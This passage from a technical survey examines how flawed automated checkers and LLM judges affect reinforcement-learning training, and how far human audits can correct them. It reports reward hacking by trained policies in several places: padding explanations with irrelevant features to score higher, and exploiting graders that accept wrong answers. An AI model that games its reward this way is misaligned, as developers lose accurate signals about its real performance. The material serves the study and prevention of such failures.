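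Whichever explanation is right, an improvement in Qwen2.5-Math on an old test is weak evidence that a checker works. If random rewards can raise its score by 21 points, a study that reports a similar gain from a flawed checker needs a run with random rewards for comparison. Preferably, it should also include a model from another family and a newer test.

This is a serious problem for the survey's conclusions, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Many also used other models, and not every Qwen model is known to have this weakness. Gupta and Joshi also note that the trained policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, that most tasks were mathematical, and that several important results came from a single run or a single pairing of policy and grader. They compare only the direction of effects because the studies differ too much to compare sizes. Only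 seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training.

### Measuring hacking against an exact reference

Most tasks that need a grader have no program that can compute the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues found an exception in the rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. The rules take ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations, and return "allow" or "block". The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features were enough to settle each decision. The model being trained had to explain the decisions, and the true reward measured whether it cited the right features without adding irrelevant ones.

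The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several flawed checkers and tested it on 96 new cases. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Training directly on this reward raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

| Training reward | Reward it reported at the end | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
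| Does the answer include the relevant features? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision itself right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The first two checkers did not penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to list more of them. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The third checker did not assess the explanation, only the decision. Every answer soon had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. This is a milder failure than hacking.

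Before training, the researchers had measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The first checker did so 21% of the time and the third 50%, no better than chance. The first did more harm despite its lower error rate, because its mistakes favoured something the policy could easily produce. The rate and direction of the errors, together with a short trial to see how quickly the reward reached its maximum, predicted which kind of failure would follow. This goes further than Egashira and colleagues, who showed only that the error rate was not enough.

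Training with the first checker produced a lower true reward than exact training in all ten repeat runs. The difference was clear in seven of them, but its size varied. The researchers used only small models and one training method. Measuring a checker this way also requires explanations of known quality, which are much harder to obtain outside a closed set of rules.

### What the training record can't reveal

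In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) ask whether a developer could detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. They assume that the checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The share of answers accepted can then rise while the share that are right falls. If the checker accepts 50% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, 45% of all answers are right. If it later accepts 60% but 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all answers are right.

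Their analysis also shows how such errors can build up. Accepted wrong answers influence each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so as they become more common, they push the policy more strongly towards producing similar ones. A second effect can strengthen or oppose this one. Features that distinguish right answers from rejected ones, such as a tidy layout, may be even more common in accepted wrong answers.

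The researchers then prove that no one can detect these errors from the record alone, which contains the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and everything calculated from them. The same checker could give the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong. Training would then run the same way and leave the same record in both cases, so any alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce the number of accepted wrong answers without also reducing the number of right answers.

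The proof covers methods that must work regardless of which answers are correct. A person who finds empty boxes in a batch of accepted answers knows that they are wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues get such knowledge from audits, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. They use the results to adjust the updates so that accepted errors become rarer and right answers more common. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and auditing only some of the answers reversed that fall.

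## How many human verdicts an automated checker can replace

A developer who audits a flawed checker, as Moya and colleagues did, still needs people, but far fewer than one per answer. The number depends partly on where the verdicts come from.

| Source of verdicts | Human work before training | Cost of one more verdict | Questions covered | Usual error | Can the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
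| Timed raters | Recruiting and training raters | 3–10 minutes of a person's time | Any that a person can judge | Accepts wrong answers that look right | Yes |
| Rules and a key | A short answer per question | Almost nothing | Short, settled answers | Rejects right answers | Rarely |
| Program tests | A test suite per problem | Computing time | Code | Accepts some wrong programs, rejects unusual right ones | Sometimes |
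| Model grader and a key | An answer per question | About 0.2–0.3 cents | Answers with a key, in any wording | Varies with the grader | Yes, with some graders |
| Claim search | Choosing the sources | Seconds on many processors | Factual answers of any length | Rejects true but obscure claims | Yes, by padding |
| Rubric and grader | Up to several expert hours per question | A fraction of a cent or more | Open questions | Credits criteria only partly met | Yes, especially with a weak grader |
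| Proof checker (Lean) | A formal statement per problem | Seconds of computing | Formal mathematics | Depends on the translation | Only through a faulty statement |
| Majority vote | None | Extra answers from the policy | Short answers | Accepts common mistakes | Yes, by repeating itself |

The costs come from different tasks and years, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For example, claim search has become much faster since SAFE, whose fixed instructions alone cost about 60 cents per biography. The human work also varies widely, from minutes for a short answer key to hours for a rubric, and professional rates often exceed $100 an hour.

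### Correcting machine verdicts with a few human ones

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are right. A grader can mark a large number of answers cheaply, but its average may be off. To find out by how much, people mark a small random sample that the grader has marked too. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula that amounts to:

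estimate = grader's acceptance rate on the large set + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the small set

For example, a grader accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People and the grader then both mark another 200:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 116 | 8 |
| People reject | 22 | 54 |

People accept 62% of these 200 answers and the grader accepts 69%. The grader's rate is seven percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 63%.

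The correction also makes the estimate more precise than the human verdicts alone would. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 2.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human verdicts on their own. Reaching 2.7 points without the grader would take about 315 human verdicts. If the developer gives the grader's verdicts the best weight, which is about 0.7 here, the 200 are worth about 364. Having the grader mark a million answers instead of 10,000 would raise that only to 370, because the gain can't exceed

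1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts, here 0.68.

Another approach estimates the grader's two error rates. In the example, the grader accepts 94% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.65. Subtracting the false positive rate from 70% and dividing by J gives about 64%. Estimates of the error rates are unreliable when there are few human verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the rates to a plausible range calculated from the human sample. This can bias the final estimate slightly but makes it vary less. The restriction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% with separate estimates for different levels of the grader's confidence.

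### At most twice the data

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human verdicts any such correction can save. They assume that verdicts are simply right or wrong, that people mark a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning correct on average. They also assume that the grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed. A developer who would need 1,000 human verdicts without the grader still needs at least 500 with it, however many answers the grader marks.

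The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to how much human work a grader saves. If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and a grader judges 90 of those answers correctly, the grader at best catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, so half of its rejections are false. Each human verdict combined with the grader's verdicts is then worth 1.8 human verdicts without them. A grader that accepts every answer also judges 90 of the 100 correctly, but it gives no information about which ones are wrong, so it saves no human work.

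The researchers calculated the possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama2-7B.

A weak grader can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader marks a two-choice test using its own answers as the key, and every model it grades is right wherever the grader is right. A model then loses a point for each question it gets right that the grader got wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

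The limit rises if the grader is more accurate than the model. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human verdict could be worth up to four. Dorner and colleagues therefore exempt tasks where checking is much easier than answering. An answer key often makes checking much easier, because the grader only has to compare two answers, while the model has to solve the problem.

### From measuring a model to training it

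The theorem is about estimating an average, whereas training needs a verdict on each answer. The theorem doesn't limit how many of those verdicts a grader can supply. Even a grader with a low but positive J pushes the policy in the right direction if the grader's errors are random.

Correcting the average does not fix the individual verdicts either. If the developer in the example subtracted seven points from every reward, GRPO would cancel the change when it subtracted the group's mean reward. Any of the 22 wrongly accepted answers would still receive a positive advantage if its group also contained a rejected answer.

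The limit does apply when a developer measures the policy during training. As the policy improves, it may overtake a grader that started out more accurate, and the grader then saves less human work. The correction also assumes that the answers people marked resemble the rest. Verdicts collected at step 100 can't correct a grader that the policy has learned to exploit by step 400, so people have to keep marking new answers. Dorner and colleagues did not study training, but both problems follow from their assumptions.

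### Graders that make the same mistakes

Adding more automated graders to avoid the cost of hiring people helps much less if the graders make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

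The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be as informative:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

where k is the number of graders. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking them to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped.

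Many of the pairs were ambiguous, and the majority of people may sometimes be wrong. But Kohli found the same problem on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with settled labels. The nine models were worth 1.99 votes there, and the best single model scored 95.5%, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the test to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes. On three sets of questions, the panel estimated the spread of human opinion as accurately as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would.

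Replacing one or two of the most accurate models in panels of five or seven with less accurate ones made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

Training the same grader a second time adds even less independent evidence than using a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of two graders trained with different random seeds, but otherwise identical, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A policy that learns to get wrong answers past one such grader may well get them past the other.

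### Putting a model in an annotator's place

Developers also use models as direct substitutes for human annotators, the people who label data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding when this is justified. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each example, compare how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
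2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's figure, because people cost more. The model wins if its own figure is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

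Suppose the model and an annotator tie on 90 of 100 examples, the model does better on four, and the annotator does better on six. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on 94% of examples, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 96%. With an allowance of ten percentage points, the model wins even though it did slightly worse.

The researchers tried six models with several prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. A suitable model therefore often exists, but a particular model may not pass. The test measures agreement with people, so a model could pass because it accepts fluent answers as readily as hurried raters do.

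In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and model labels as training data. They trained small classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost $0.083 per comment and GPT-5.2 labels about $0.001. The table gives the range of macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights both categories equally, over four classifiers.

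| Source of labels | Comments | Cost | Macro-F1 | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.724–0.760 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.724–0.748 | 21–39% |

Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels than on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The mix of errors was also similar to that with human labels, with about two false alarms for every missed comment, compared with about three for classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were more often confident when wrong than those trained on human labels, so a moderator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would miss more errors. Active learning, which selects the most informative comments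 for people to label, did not reliably beat choosing comments at random.

The result depended on how the researchers asked for the labels. They first asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. When they asked a single question instead, GPT-5.2 called many more comments hostile. The researchers still needed people to judge the results, because all the scores depend on 1,200 comments that at least three people had labelled.

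Eight cents is a low price for a human verdict. The annotators made about 8,150 judgements in roughly 26 paid hours, or one every 11 seconds, on comments with a median length of 14 words. At the same pay, a three-minute verdict on a long answer would cost about 60 cents. Machine labels also cost more for harder tasks. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or four cents each.

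The classifiers also learned from a fixed set of comments, whereas a policy writes its own answers and can learn to produce ones that the grader wrongly accepts. Cheap labels that work well for training a classifier may therefore work poorly as a reward.

### Where human time pays most

Writing answer keys is usually most worthwhile for questions with short, settled answers, because one key can be used to check every answer to its question and makes a model grader more accurate. Doubtful keys are worth checking a second time for the same reason.

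When a strict rule checks answers, it makes sense to audit the ones it rejects, especially on hard questions where it rejects whole groups. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, someone who read 100 properly formatted answers the rule rejected would find about 38 mistakes, and could often prevent similar ones by adding another rule. Reading the answers it accepted would reveal few mistakes.

With a model grader or a rubric, the accepted answers matter more, because exploitable errors appear there. The audit has to continue throughout training. At three minutes per answer, reading 100 randomly chosen accepted answers at each of 20 checkpoints would take 100 hours, compared with 51,200 hours for rating every answer in the earlier illustration. If an exploit affects 3% of accepted answers, a batch of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Auditors still have to recognise it,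 so they need more time and better access to evidence than Wen and colleagues' raters had.

Labelling only the disputed items works well for cleaning up an existing set of labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), several models relabelled examples from four collections, and two experts reviewed every example where the models disagreed with the original label. The original label was wrong in 28% to 62% of these cases, depending on the collection. Overall, 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong, so checking at random would have found far fewer errors per hour. Removing or reversing suspect labels in the training data improved models by up to 4%. But the experts didn't review labels that the models agreed with, so they could not find mistakes that the models shared with the original labels.

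Kohli's figures suggest how many mistakes this could miss. The nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and their majority was wrong on about 251 of those. They agreed on the other 319 and were wrong on about 29. Having people label every disputed pair would therefore remove about 90% of the panel's errors. The remaining 29 or so would be hard to spot because the models agreed on them, and they could be the most harmful in training. Buying labels only where a majority vote looks uncertain has the same weakness. Part of the budget should therefore go to labeling a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree.

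What people are asked to label also matters. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search for documents before answering and should decline if the search fails. Labelling whether the search had succeeded was more useful for estimating how often a system behaved as intended than labelling whether the final answer was right.

### More human labels or better checkers

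The best argument for more human labels is that they contain information a training run can't produce. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't reveal which answers were wrongly accepted. Extra graders add little if they share errors. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to weight the models' votes, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel of models and nine independent voters.

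Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs provide the strongest evidence for better checkers. About 65% of the policy's latest credits were wrong under the weak grader, compared with about 20% under the strong one. Human labels could have revealed the problem, but the weak grader would have kept giving wrong rewards until someone retrained or replaced it. More labels from people as hurried as Wen and colleagues' raters could even make the problem worse.

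A small human sample can help a developer choose between the two. In the example with 200 answers, the grader's verdicts are right 85% of the time and the policy's answers 62% of the time, so the grader can catch many of the policy's mistakes. If the policy's accuracy rises to 85% and the grader's stays the same, the limit of two applies. Having that grader mark more answers would save little human work, and the developer would need a better grader, an answer key or more people.
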